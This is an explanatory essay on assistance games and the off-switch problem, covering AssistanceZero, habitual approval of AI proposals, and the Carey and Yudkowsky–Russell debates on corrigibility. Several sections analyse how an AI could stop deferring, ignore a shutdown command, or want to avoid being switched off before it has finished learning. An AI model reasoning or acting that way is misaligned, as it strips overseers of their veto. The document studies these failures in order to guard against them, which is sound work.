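The machine learns by Bayes' rule. It multiplies the probability of each goal by the chance that a person with that goal would have acted as this person did, then rescales the results to add up to 1. For example, a building assistant thinks it equally likely that a wall should be three or four blocks high, and builds it four high. The person then breaks a block in the top row. If someone who wants three rows would do this 60% of the time, and someone who wants four only 2% of the time, the probability of three rows rises to

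0.5 × 0.60 / (0.5 × 0.60 + 0.5 × 0.02) = 97%

and the assistant can remove the rest of the row.

Because the person and the system share a reward, the person also gains by showing their goal clearly. *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment*, a 2017 paper on this kind of teaching, traces the word "cooperative" in the older name to this incentive. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give an example with office supplies. A person makes two items, each a paperclip or a staple. A robot watches, then makes 90 of one item or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ and a staple 1 − θ, and only the person knows θ. Here are two choices for someone with θ = 0.49, who slightly prefers staples.

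| Person makes | Value | Robot then makes | Value | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two staples | 1.02 | 90 staples | 45.90 | 46.92 |
| One of each | 1.00 | 50 of each | 50.00 | 51.00 |

Someone working alone would do better to make two staples, but the robot would take that as a sign of a strong preference for staples. By making one of each, the person gives up 0.02 and gains 4.10. In the best joint strategy, the person makes one of each whenever θ is between about 0.45 and 0.55.

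The same happened in simulations of a robot learning its way around a map. An efficient demonstration went straight to the best spot and stayed there, so the robot learned little about the rest of the map. A demonstration chosen to teach also visited other good spots, and the robot did better afterwards. Designers should expect experienced users to behave differently when a machine is observing them, and a machine built on the opposite assumption will misinterpret their behavior.

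### Planning with a hidden goal

Finding the best pair of policies is hard because each depends on the other. Researchers often simplify the problem by fixing the person's policy, usually by assuming a model of how people behave. They then look for the machine's best response, the policy that gives the highest J with that person.

Once the person's policy is fixed, the machine can treat the person's actions as part of how the world responds to it, and the person's goal, θ, as a hidden fact about the world. The result is a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, the standard model for planning when part of the situation is hidden. The machine assigns a probability to every possible goal and updates these probabilities as it observes more. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that the machine needs only these probabilities and the current state to act optimally, so it doesn't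 have to store the full history.

The machine's best response accounts for both what an action achieves and what the machine will learn from it. The machine therefore asks, watches or acts as the situation requires, without separate thresholds for when to do each. But exact solutions take far too much computation for all but small problems. Fixing the person's policy also prevents the person from adapting, so the machine benefits from the person's teaching only if the model already includes that teaching.

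Assistance games appeal to AI developers mainly because the reward depends on the person's goal, not their approval. Most chatbots go through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which the model learns to produce answers that people rate highly. People can rate harmful help highly, as most participants did in Sabour and Liu's shopping experiment. In an assistance game, a machine that hides a mistake still loses the reward. But developers can calculate that reward only in training, where they choose the goals themselves.

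### AssistanceZero

Until 2025, researchers had solved assistance games only with around ten or twenty possible goals. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) built one with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals in the video game Minecraft. The person and the assistant build a house in a space 11 blocks long, 10 wide and 10 high, using ten types of block, including air. Only the person can see the plan for the house. They share a reward, gaining one point for each correct block placed or wrong block removed and losing one for each mistake.

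Laidlaw and colleagues first trained a model of the person to imitate recorded players. They then trained an assistant to work with this model using proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common reinforcement learning method that makes actions more likely when higher rewards follow them. The resulting assistant was no help. The rewards depended on the person's actions as well as the assistant's, so it was hard to tell which of the assistant's actions had helped. Even a sensible guess about the plan sometimes lost a point. Early in training, the clearest pattern was that placing or breaking blocks tended to lose points, so the assistant learned to do almost nothing.

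Rewarding the assistant only for its own actions and adding a training signal for placing correct blocks helped a little. Laidlaw and colleagues warn that the first change could be dangerous, because an assistant rewarded only for its own work may gain by stopping the person from working.

AssistanceZero separates predicting the goal from deciding what to do. It is based on AlphaZero, a program that reached superhuman strength at chess and Go by searching through possible moves. AlphaZero can search because it is given the rules and can compute the result of each move. A building assistant isn't given the person's next action or the correct blocks, so AssistanceZero's neural network has to predict them. It has four outputs. Two, as in AlphaZero, suggest promising actions and estimate how well things will go from the current position. The other two predict the person's next action and the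 type of block that belongs in each place.

To choose an action, the program simulates taking it, draws a likely response from its predictions of the person, and averages the reward over the plans the person might have. It repeats this for many sequences of actions and favours those with the highest average reward. For example, placing a stone block that has a 70% chance of being right is worth 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 points, before counting any later effects. At 40% it is worth −0.2, so the assistant does better to wait and watch. During training, the program plays many games with the simulated person and corrects its predictions using that person's actual plan and moves.

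The table shows how each assistant did with the same simulated person on houses that were not used in training.

| Assistant | Person's building actions | House completed | Share built by assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 200 | 70.8% | – |
| PPO | 203 | 71.6% | 0% |
| PPO with both changes | 191 | 74.1% | 7% |
| AssistanceZero | 158 | 79.8% | 27% |

With AssistanceZero, the simulated person did 21% less building and completed more of the house. Turning off the search after training barely changed the results, so the advantage did not come from extra computation during the game.

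The quality of the assistant depended heavily on the choice of simulated person. Laidlaw and colleagues compared eight models of the person with real players, who completed 42% of a house in five minutes. Models trained purely to earn reward completed about 96%, predicted people's actions badly and produced the worst assistants. A model that only imitated people was too slow, completing 17%. The best assistants came from models that combined imitation with planning, and the one the researchers chose completed 44%.

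Sixteen people then tested AssistanceZero. Each person built the same house five times, first for practice and then, in random order, alone, with AssistanceZero, with an expert human helper, and with an assistant trained to imitate a human helper. On a five-point scale of helpfulness, they gave AssistanceZero 3.1, the human 4.0 and the imitating assistant 1.7. They needed significantly fewer building actions with AssistanceZero than alone. They were impressed that AssistanceZero learned from corrections. After someone broke one or two wrong blocks, it often removed the others.

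This is good evidence that assistance games can work on a large problem, but weaker evidence that they are better than current ways of training chatbots. The imitating assistant had learned from only nine recorded sessions, and the study did not include RLHF, which is hard to apply to single moves in a building game. Participants could also see the plan laid over the game, so they could spot a wrong block immediately. People asking for help with an essay or an investment have no such plan to check against, and may keep whatever the assistant produces.

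### Learning together over many rounds

A person and an assistant may also have to work out together what their signals mean. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) gives the first efficient methods for doing this that come with a guarantee. In each round of the game, the person has a preference and takes an action. The assistant sees the action but not the preference and responds, and then both receive the same reward.

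The problem is hard because there are so many possible strategies. With ten preferences and ten actions each, there are 10¹⁰ ways for the person to match actions to preferences and 10¹⁰ ways for the assistant to respond, so 10²⁰ pairs. The new methods avoid searching through them all. Over T rounds, they guarantee a total reward of at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of what the best fixed pair of strategies would have earned, minus a shortfall that grows roughly as T to the power 3/4. If the two agree on a code in advance, the shortfall grows roughly as the square root of T. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the average shortfall after 10,000 rounds is 0.1 per round without the code and 0.01 with it.

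The same paper proves that no efficient method can guarantee a share above 63% unless RP and NP, two classes of computing problem, are the same, which most computer scientists doubt. A particular pair may do much better, since 63% is a worst-case minimum.

Three of the assumptions limit how far the guarantee applies to real assistants. The person has to follow an algorithm too, one that changes strategy rarely enough for the assistant to keep up. The assistant learns the true reward after every round, whereas a real one usually gets a rating or nothing. Preferences can change from round to round but not in response to what the assistant does, so the guarantee doesn't cover an assistant that influences what people want.

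### Inferring a goal in one round

*Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) shows that some assistants never correct a mistaken first guess, whatever the person does, and describes a class of games in which one action by the person can correct the assistant. In the paper's example, a person and a robot have stacked two blocks and will each add one more, with the person going first. Shape A needs both new blocks at the side, while Shape B needs one at the side and one on top, in either order.

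The robot initially gives shape A a probability of 25%. It assumes that people act as if they were alone, so someone who wants A always places a block at the side, and someone who wants B does so half the time. If the person places a block at the side, the probability of A becomes

0.25 × 1 / (0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 0.5) = 40%

The robot still assigns B the higher probability, so it puts its block on top and completes B. If the person puts a block on top instead, the robot assigns B a probability of 1 and places its own block at the side. Either way, someone who wants A can't get it. The same is true whenever the robot's starting probability for A is below one third.

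The solution is for each party to take account of the other's reasoning. A person who wants B can always start with the top block, because the order doesn't matter, so starting with a block at the side signals A. A robot that expects people to reason this way will build the right shape from any starting probability between 0 and 1. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that one round of such reasoning gives an optimal strategy whenever each goal has its own action that reveals it and leaves the person no worse off. The calculation is fast, but few everyday tasks are likely to meet this condition, and the method was tested only on this simulated example.

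People who don't know the convention can do worse with the new robot. If the 25% is accurate and people still act as if they were alone, the old robot fails the 25% of people who want A, while the new one fails the 37.5% who want B but happen to start at the side. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac reply to this type of worry that the new robot responds more to what people do, which gives them more control. This is reasonable if people use the robot often enough to learn its convention, because they can then get either shape every time, whereas practice doesn't help with the old robot.

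### When the model of the person is wrong

What the machine infers depends on its assumptions about how people behave. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that their simulated robot did best when it expected people to be fairly good, but not perfect, at pursuing their goals. A robot that expects random behaviour learns nothing from what people do. If it expects perfection, it may be unable to tell which goal a person has, because many different goals can lead to the same best action.

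Deference causes a more specific error, because the machine can mistake it for agreement. Say an assistant has built a wall and gives it a 70% chance of being what the person wants. Its model assumes that people leave correct walls alone and fix nine out of ten wrong ones. If the person leaves the wall standing, the assistant raises the probability to

0.7 / (0.7 + 0.3 × 0.1) = 96%

But if this person tends to go along with the assistant and fixes only two out of ten wrong walls, the probability should be

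0.7 / (0.7 + 0.3 × 0.8) = 74%

With the values from the email example, the assistant should ask at 74%, but at 96% it will go ahead. Uncertainty about the goal doesn't prevent this mistake. The assistant would also have to be uncertain about how readily the person objects. It could learn this by occasionally checking its work in a way that requires more than a "yes".

### When the true goal is not on the list

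Bayes' rule multiplies each goal's starting probability, so a goal that starts at zero stays at zero whatever the person does. A machine with an incomplete list of goals can also become confident in the wrong one. If it considers two goals equally likely, and the person then does something that has a 1% chance under the first and a 0.1% chance under the second, the probability of the first rises to 91%, even though neither goal explains the action well. In the email example, that is high enough for the machine to act.

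One remedy is to include "something else" as a possible goal. If the machine gives this goal a starting probability of 10%, splits the remaining 90% equally between the two listed goals, and assumes that "something else" would lead to the observed action 10% of the time, the first goal ends up at only 30%. The machine would then ask the person. But the designer has to guess both 10% figures, and if they are too high, the machine will ask all the time.

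*Flexible Agent Alignment with Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog* (Ma, Qu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that updates its list of the user's possible goals during a conversation. A shopper might start by asking for cake ingredients, then specify a vanilla cake for 12, then rule out dairy. As the conversation continues, a language model proposes goals, removes those that no longer fit and compares the rest in pairs.

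In a test with 30 multiple-choice questions, the method picked the right answer every time when that answer was guaranteed to be among the candidates, while simpler prompts led to the right answer 56% to 63% of the time. When a model generated the candidates without that guarantee, the method was right 33% of the time, about the same as the alternatives. Better ranking can't make up for a goal missing from the list, and if people form their wishes during the conversation, as some critics of assistance games argue, a complete list may not exist at the start.

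### How far this is from training language models

Current methods of training language models mostly leave out the user's hidden goal. *Rufus-Air* (2026), an open recipe for training a model, ends with a stage of RLHF on 75,815 prompts. A fixed reward model scores each response, and longer responses lose points. The assistant doesn't have to find out which of several possible goals the user has.

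*Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026) comes closer. A language model plays a user with a particular intent, and the assistant learns over whole conversations, so it can benefit later from asking a question early. But the assistant's reward is the simulated user's average rating per turn, so it could still score well by pleasing the user without achieving what they wanted.

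Laidlaw and colleagues outline how to use a full assistance game instead. One language model would play a person with a task that the assistant can't see, and another would judge at the end whether the assistant had completed it. For programming, the hidden goal could be a set of tests, some of them unknown even to the simulated person. The assistant would then be rewarded for finding bugs the person had missed. This is only a proposal, and it would move part of the problem to the judge, which would have to recognise good work from a description of the task.

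Ma and colleagues argue that language-model agents do not reliably track their uncertainty about what a user wants, though newer models have some of this ability. In *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026), models placed pieces according to a user's instructions, some of them ambiguous. All three models whose beliefs the researchers measured asked more often when they were less certain which piece the user meant. GPT-5 asked by far the most, and almost all the questions named the piece causing the confusion. Asking which piece someone means is much easier than working out what they want from a week-long project, so these results don't contradict Ma and colleagues' view of longer tasks.

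Developers can also avoid some guesswork by training an assistant to increase what the person can do, without inferring a specific goal. Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025) trained a coding assistant this way in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, using only existing text. In a study, 18 participants preferred it to a strong alternative 78% of the time. It made 38% fewer suggestions, and participants accepted a larger share of them. The approach is meant to leave important decisions to the person, which would also give them more chances to form their own views. However, the study compared preferences and acceptance, and accepting a suggestion doesn't show that it was right.

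How well assistants trained with simulated people work will depend on how realistically those people defer to them. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues tested REVOIR with an inattentive simulated user and found it reasonably robust. A harder test would use simulated users who give up their own position as often as the statisticians in Herdağdelen and colleagues' trial. A well-designed assistant should learn from such users that their agreement is weak evidence of what they want if it comes after the assistant has argued for an option.

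## Keeping the person's veto meaningful

Even an assistant that is good at inferring what someone wants will sometimes be wrong, so people also need the power to stop it. This veto can fail because the assistant has a reason to act without asking. It can also fail because the person approves whatever the assistant proposes, which can itself give the assistant a reason to act without asking.

### The off-switch game

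Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, reduce the problem to one person, one machine and one proposed action. In this very small assistance game, the action is worth U to both, but only the person knows U. The machine has only probabilities for its possible values. The machine moves first and has three options:

- act at once, which is worth U;
- switch itself off, which is worth 0;
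- announce the action and wait, so that the person can allow it or switch the machine off.

A person who knows U and chooses well allows the action when U is positive and stops it when U is negative. Deferring to them is therefore worth U or 0, whichever is larger. The proof that the machine can't lose by deferring takes two lines, in which E means the average over the values U might have:

Value of deferring = E[max(U, 0)]

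Since max(U, 0) is never less than U or 0, E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0)

The right-hand side is the value of acting or stopping, whichever is better. Deferring is strictly better if the action could turn out either good or bad.

Suppose an action is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. (These numbers, and the variations on them below, are illustrations and do not come from the paper.)

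Act: 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2

Stop: 0

Defer: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6

The veto is worth 4 units here because, like the factory pump inspection that was worth 5, it removes the bad outcomes and keeps the good ones. If the machine were 99% sure that the action was good, acting would be worth 9.8 and deferring 9.9, so the veto would add only 0.1. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that a machine with no uncertainty should defer only to a person who never makes mistakes. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) likewise finds that uncertainty is necessary for deference when people sometimes make mistakes.

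In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the machine produced the most value when its uncertainty matched the evidence. Extra uncertainty gave it more reason to defer but made it less useful, especially when it had many actions to choose from. Designers therefore can't keep the person's veto meaningful just by making the machine as uncertain as possible.

*The Veto Variable* (2026) points out that the result also requires that the person's decisions provide some information about what is good for them, and that the machine can't get the same information elsewhere.

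### People who make mistakes

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that takes an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. The car should not offer the toddler an off switch, because there is little doubt about what the car should do and the toddler is a poor judge of driving.

Adults make mistakes too. Suppose the person wrongly stops a good action, or wrongly allows a bad one, with probability e. In the example, deferring is then worth

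0.6 × (1 − e) × 10 − 0.4 × e × 10 = 6 − 10e

and beats acting only if e is below 0.4. A machine that acts alone is wrong 40% of the time, so the person has to be wrong less often than that.

In the model that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use, people make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. The chance that a person allows an action is

1 / (1 + exp(−U/β))

where a larger β means a more error-prone person. With β = 5, someone would misjudge an action worth 10 or −10 about 12% of the time, and one worth 1 or −1 about 45% of the time. Habitual approval doesn't fit this model, because someone who hasn't read a request can't tell that the stakes are high.

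### People who approve without checking

Now suppose the person approves a share d of proposals unchecked and judges the rest correctly. Unchecked proposals are worth 2 on average, as if the machine had acted alone, and checked ones are worth 6. Deferring is therefore worth

2d + 6(1 − d) = 6 − 4d

Asking is never worse than acting alone if it takes none of the person's time. But if each request takes 1 unit of their time, the machine does better to act alone once d is above 0.75.

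| Approved unchecked | Value of asking, after its cost | Value of acting alone |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5.0 | 2 |
| 50% | 3.0 | 2 |
| 75% | 2.0 | 2 |
| 90% | 1.4 | 2 |

At 90%, the person would still have stopped one bad action in ten, but they lose that chance once the machine stops asking. The machine is working as designed and still maximising the person's expected utility, but the veto has disappeared because the person rarely used it. The machine also gets no more evidence about d after it stops asking, so it cannot detect whether the person becomes more careful.

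Higher stakes justify asking less attentive people. If an action has probability q of doing harm h, and a request costs c, asking beats acting as long as

d < 1 − c/(qh)

In the example, qh is 0.4 × 10 = 4, which gives the threshold of 0.75. If an action has a 5% chance of doing 200 units of harm, qh is 10 and the threshold is 0.9.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues cover the extreme case. If the person's answer has nothing to do with the value of the action, the machine can never gain by asking. They also prove a more general formula for a machine whose estimate of U follows a normal curve with mean μ and variance σ². The gain from deferring is

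σ²S − |μ|C

where S measures how steeply the person's chance of allowing an action rises with its value, and C is the chance that the person overrides the machine's best guess. Someone who approves everything has an S of 0 and never overrides a machine that favours acting, so both terms are 0. Someone who answers at random also has an S of 0 but does override the machine, so asking them does harm.

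### What an empty approval teaches the machine

A machine that learns from unchecked approvals can also mistake them for agreement, as with the wall that the person left standing. Say it takes the person's answers to be 90% reliable. After one approval, the probability that the action is good rises from 0.60 to

0.6 × 0.9 / (0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1) = 0.93

If the person approves everything, the approval carries no information, and the probability that the action is harmless should have stayed at 0.60. Instead, the machine now calculates that it is wrong about this kind of action 7% of the time and that the person is wrong 10% of the time. By that calculation, it should act without asking next time, even if asking takes no time or effort. After one uninformative approval, the person no longer has a say over a kind of action that does harm in 40% of cases.

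*CIRL corrigibility is fragile*, a 2022 analysis by Freedman and Gleave, similarly warns that if a machine wrongly assumes people are rational, it will draw false conclusions when they approve a plan with subtly harmful effects. Freedman and Gleave suggest asking only about small steps that people can judge easily, but a household robot that asks before it picks up each mug would be practically useless.

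A machine that knows d can correct for it. If the person always approves good actions, and approves bad ones only when not checking, then after an approval

P(good) = 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.4d)

This is 75% when d is 0.5 and 67% when d is 0.75. Refusals don't need to be discounted this way, because someone who isn't checking never refuses.

### Requests that carry information

Even an attentive person may lack information that the machine has. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, describe an assistant with some code for deleting files. The person knows which version of the operating system their computer runs, and the assistant knows whether the code is old or new. The four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these values:

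| | Old code | New code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, a person with version 1.0 should refuse, because the code is worth −1 on average, and a person with version 2.0 should agree, because it is worth 2. The overall average is then 1. The average rises to 1.75 if the assistant runs old code without asking and asks only about new code. So the best joint policy can include acting without permission, even when the person is perfectly rational. However, people with version 2.0 then lose the chance to refuse old code.

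If the person has more information, or the assistant has less, the best policy can be for the assistant to ask even less often. But if the assistant could tell the person which code it had, the person could make every decision and the average would rise to 2. This is a reason for the assistant to include its evidence when it asks for approval, rather than just asking "Proceed?"

Tong (2026), in *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry*, shows how a person's trust can stop a machine from raising the alarm. A warehouse robot is about to make a fast grab from a high shelf. Its sensors show that a bracket is giving way, which the operator can't see. The grab is worth 430 if the shelf is sound and −840 if it isn't. The operator puts the chance of a hazard at 30%, so from the operator's point of view the grab is worth

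0.7 × 430 − 0.3 × 840 = 49

and the operator would approve it. Asking costs 100 and would change nothing, so the robot doesn't ask, and the load probably falls.

The outcome changes if the robot asks only when it has detected a danger and the operator knows this. The operator then infers the hazard from the request and stops the grab, so the only loss is the 100 for asking. Tong concludes that designers should make requests credible, or rare enough to be informative. Over many rounds, the robot can even benefit from asking when it expects approval, because the request changes what the operator believes next time.

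The robot in this model can only go ahead or ask. A real robot should also be able to abandon a plan without waiting for anyone to agree if its sensors show that the plan is dangerous.

### When neither side has a reason to start

In *The Oversight Game*, Overman and Bayati (2025) study longer tasks. At each step the machine either acts or asks, while the person either trusts or checks. Both choose at the same moment, because people can't watch everything a machine does. The person can change an action only if the machine asks and the person checks. If the machine asks and the person trusts, the action goes ahead as if the machine had never asked.

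Their main theorem is that, under certain conditions, if the machine benefits from switching from asking to acting, the switch can't harm the person. The conditions hold, for example, when the person and the machine receive the same reward. But the theorem takes the person's behaviour as given. If the person trusts every request, dropping the requests only saves effort, so the theorem holds even though nobody is checking anything.

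One of their simulations gives both players a penalty of 50 for an unsafe action and a cost of 0.1 each for asking and checking. At a step where the machine is about to do something unsafe and a check would prevent it, these values give both players

| | Person trusts | Person checks |
|---|---|---|
| Machine acts | −50 | −50.1 |
| Machine asks | −50.1 | −0.2 |

The machine and the person do best if the machine asks and the person checks. But once the machine acts alone and the person trusts it, neither gains by changing unless the other changes too. Overman and Bayati prove that a safe stable arrangement exists, but their proof doesn't rule out unsafe ones like this. With such a large penalty, the pair can leave the unsafe arrangement fairly easily, because the machine should go back to asking as long as the person would check more than one request in 500. Leaving is harder when requests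 are more burdensome or the harm is smaller.

The simulated players avoided the trap. They started out asking and checking about half the time, and unsafe behaviour fell from about 15% to zero. In a second test, a language model played the person in tasks such as managing a smart lock. Neither test shows what would happen with people who already approve everything out of habit.

### Whether the machine should simply obey

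Designers could avoid these calculations by making the machine follow every order. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) examines the drawbacks, using a model in which a person gives orders and the machine infers from them what the person wants. The best possible machine follows every order only if the person never makes mistakes. Otherwise it does better by sometimes disobeying, and in the long run disobeying helps most with people who make the most mistakes. For instance, a self-driving car shouldn't let a child turn on manual driving by accident.

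This result assumes that the machine's list of things the person might care about is complete. In simulations, a machine with an incomplete list obeyed less than it should have and could do worse than one that followed every order. A machine with irrelevant extra items on its list was more obedient and still did better than one that followed every order. Milli and colleagues therefore advise designers to err on the side of obedience for now. They also propose a trial period in which the machine follows every order and records how often its own inferences would have led to the same action. If the match is poor, the list is probably incomplete and the machine should go on obeying.

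Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, argues that whether a machine obeys a stop command should not depend on its inferences at all. In one example, a machine has a 10% chance of containing a programming error that turns a minus sign into a plus. With the error, it may calculate that an action is worth 54 when it is really worth −50, and ignore an instruction to shut down. Uncertainty about the person's wishes doesn't prevent this, because the wrong sign makes the action look good whatever the person wants. With this machine, the person can expect a loss overall, whatever orders they give. If the machine is instead built to shut down whenever told to, the person can expect a gain of 0.9.

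Carey calls the earlier theorems "no substitute for a working shutdown button" and proposes a small, separate module with verified code that can stop the machine even if the rest of it is faulty. The rest of the machine must also have no reason to remove or ignore the module. Carey tried to arrange this by adjusting the machine's rewards, but the adjustments were unreliable.

In the discussion of *CIRL corrigibility is fragile*, Gleave replies that every method can fail if someone implements it wrongly. That is true, but people need a stop button most when something else has gone wrong.

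According to *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018), researchers have debated whether this kind of conditional obedience is desirable. It can be useful for everyday orders but a flaw when someone uses the emergency stop. An assistant may reasonably question an instruction to delete a folder, as long as a competent person can always switch the assistant off.

### Whether deference ends when the machine has learned enough

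Eliezer Yudkowsky's objection applies even to a machine with no programming errors. The machine defers because the person has information it lacks. A capable machine can get this information by watching and asking, and once it expects to learn nothing more, it has no reason to defer. It can also foresee reaching that point, so it has a reason to avoid being switched off before then. Researchers call this the problem of fully updated deference. In the example at the start of this section, the reason to defer weakens as the machine becomes more certain, with the veto worth 4 units when the machine is 60% sure, 1 unit at 90% and 0.1 at 99%.

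Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) uses the example of a machine whose goal is to fill the universe with paperclips in people's favourite colour to illustrate the problem. The machine has a reason to consult people because it is uncertain about the colour. Once they say "red", it makes red paperclips. Their objection to paperclips has no effect, because the machine was uncertain only about the colour.

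In an exchange with Yudkowsky that the article also prints, Stuart Russell replies that the paperclip machine gives zero probability to what people really want, which could happen only if its designers ruled that out from the start. If the machine's final goal were only slightly wrong, people might still get 99.9% of the possible benefit, probably far more than they could achieve themselves. Russell adds that staying switched on to learn more is an action people may object to, so unless doing so is certain to be harmless, the machine has a reason to let them decide.

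Yudkowsky answers that the machine doesn't have to be certain of anything. It stops learning when more evidence is no longer worth gathering, then acts on the average of the remaining possibilities. He thinks that average will be far from human values under any rule people currently know how to write down. Even with a perfect rule, people would be unable to stop the machine, although they would have no need to.

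Astral Codex Ten says the central question is whether the machine could end up with a wrong model of people's wishes that they can't correct, and it doesn't take a side. Yudkowsky seems right on the narrower point that uncertainty supports a veto only while it lasts and doesn't protect people from errors in the rule the machine uses to learn. Russell's first reply needs a starting list that includes people's true wishes, and nobody knows how to guarantee one. It is much harder to say whether the remaining errors would be disastrous, and the exchange offers arguments about this rather than evidence.

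Present-day assistants are far from knowing everything about what people want, so the more immediate danger is that they become confident without that knowledge. A person who approves everything can cause this with a single click, as in the jump from 0.60 to 0.93.

### Measuring how often people approve unchecked

An organisation that relies on a veto needs an estimate of d, and the approval rate is a poor guide to it. If 60% of proposals are good and reviewers approve 90%, then d is (0.9 − 0.6) / 0.4, or 75%. But if 95% of proposals are good, careful reviewers approve 95% and reviewers with a d of 75% approve almost 99%. An organisation can easily miss that difference unless it knows exactly what share of the proposals are good, so the approval rate becomes less useful as the machine improves.

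A better method is to plant some bad proposals, which the system blocks even if a reviewer approves them. If reviewers approve 30 out of 40, the best estimate of d is 75%, but the 95% confidence interval is still wide, from about 60% to 86%. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) also suggests auditing a sample of approvals and asking reviewers to explain their approvals as well as their objections.

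The estimate also needs regular updates. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (2026) cites a study in which the share of cancers that radiologists caught fell from 78% to 66% across 100 consecutive readings. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) warns that repeated requests can make people approve by reflex long before anything visibly fails.

A machine that discounts approvals will sometimes have to treat a "yes" as insufficient. Suppose the bad outcome in the example costs 20 instead of 10, and d is 0.9. After an approval, the action has a 62.5% chance of being good and is worth

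0.625 × 10 − 0.375 × 20 = −1.25

The machine should then ask a second person who hasn't seen the first answer, or drop the plan.

### Keeping the veto out of the machine's calculation

The machine should use d to interpret approvals, but not to decide whether people get a veto. The organisation can list the kinds of action that always need approval, however often reviewers click "yes". In the example, at a d of 0.8, asking is worth 1.8 units and acting alone is worth 2, so this rule gives up only 0.2 units per proposal. In return, people can still veto an action if the machine's estimates are wrong or the reviewers become more careful.

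*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) builds a similar priority into the machine's goals. It keeps deference and access to the off switch separate from the reward for completing the task and ranks them higher, so that no amount of success at the task can outweigh them. This protection is weaker than Carey's separate module because it still depends on the machine applying the ranking correctly, but the two could work together.

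People also need a way to reject one action without switching the machine off. Freedman and Gleave show that if "off" is the only way to reject an action, a machine with many rounds ahead may have a reason to treat "off" as rejecting only that action and carry on. Adding a "wait" option removes that reason and leaves "off" with a single meaning.

Rules for one machine may not be enough when several interact. Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond, in *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game*, ask whether machines that defer to people individually still do so together. If each machine expects a rival to act first, waiting for a person's answer puts it at a disadvantage. Requiring all of them to wait would reduce the pressure to act first.

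A protected veto is still useless if nobody exercises it. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) uses the term "fictional human oversight" for arrangements in which reviewers cannot in practice judge independently. Its remedies include a minimum review time for safety-critical decisions and access to the original evidence. When d is high, the organisation should make changes like these to the reviewers' work rather than let the machine consult them less often about dangerous actions.

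An organisation can cut approval requests about harmless actions. In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Turan (2026) simulated a reviewer of 125 actions by a coding agent. The reviewer was fully reliable for the first 25 requests and then became 2 percentage points less reliable with each further one. When the system requested approval for every action, 57% of the dangerous ones got through. When it requested approval only for the 64% of actions it scored as riskiest, 42% of the dangerous ones got through. Turan assumed this rate of fatigue instead of measuring it, so the simulation doesn't show how many requests an organisation's own reviewers can handle. The organisation could test this by planting bad proposals and comparing how many its reviewers approve early and late in a shift.

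## Comparing partnership with serving uncertain wishes

In the assistance game and the off-switch game, the person knows what they want and the machine has to find out. But people often ask for help before they know what they want. Someone with two job offers may not know how much free time they would give up for more money, and may hope that talking it over will help them decide.

### What a partnership adds

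In a partnership design, the person and the machine form goals and reasons together, and the goal can change during the work. The machine explains its proposals, and the person can reply with reasons as well as a yes or no. They agree on who does what, for example that the machine collects facts and the person ranks the options, and either can ask to change this later. Either can also object to the other. For example, the machine might object to a request because it would harm someone else.

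*Building Machines that Learn and Think with People* (2024) calls such a system a "thought partner" and says a good one can understand the people it works with, can be understood by them, and knows enough about the world for them to discuss it on common ground. The paper proposes systems that model the person and the world and account for uncertainty, so a thought partner would still have to infer what people want. But an assistance game doesn't require people to understand the machine, so AssistanceZero can earn every point for a house even if nobody can follow its calculations.

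The assistance game is already cooperative, since the players share a reward and neither can gain at the other's expense. However, the hidden goal, θ, describes only the person's wishes and stays fixed throughout the game. Other people's interests count only as far as the person cares about them.

*Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020) has a broader idea of cooperation, in which agents look for ways to improve their welfare jointly. The capabilities it lists are understanding, communication, commitments and institutions. Players with a shared reward need to understand each other and communicate, but they have much less use for binding promises or institutions that settle disputes. Commitments and institutions become important when interests differ, which can happen even if the machine has no welfare of its own. For example, an assistant may serve a couple who want different things, or a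 bank may have told it to promote the bank's products.

### Choosing between two jobs

Suppose a city job scores 9 out of 10 for pay and 3 for free time, while a local job scores 5 and 8. If the person gives pay a weight of w and free time the remaining 1 − w, the jobs are worth

City: 9w + 3(1 − w) = 3 + 6w

Local: 5w + 8(1 − w) = 8 − 3w

In an assistance game, w is the hidden θ. Say the machine thinks it equally likely to be 0.8 or 0.4.

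| | w = 0.8 | w = 0.4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| City job | 7.8 | 5.4 | 6.6 |
| Local job | 5.6 | 6.8 | 6.2 |
| Whichever job suits the person better | 7.8 | 6.8 | 7.3 |

Without asking, the machine would recommend the city job. A question that reveals w raises the expected value from 6.6 to 7.3, so the machine should ask if the burden of answering is less than 0.7. If the person says they would rather have their evenings free, the machine recommends the local job.

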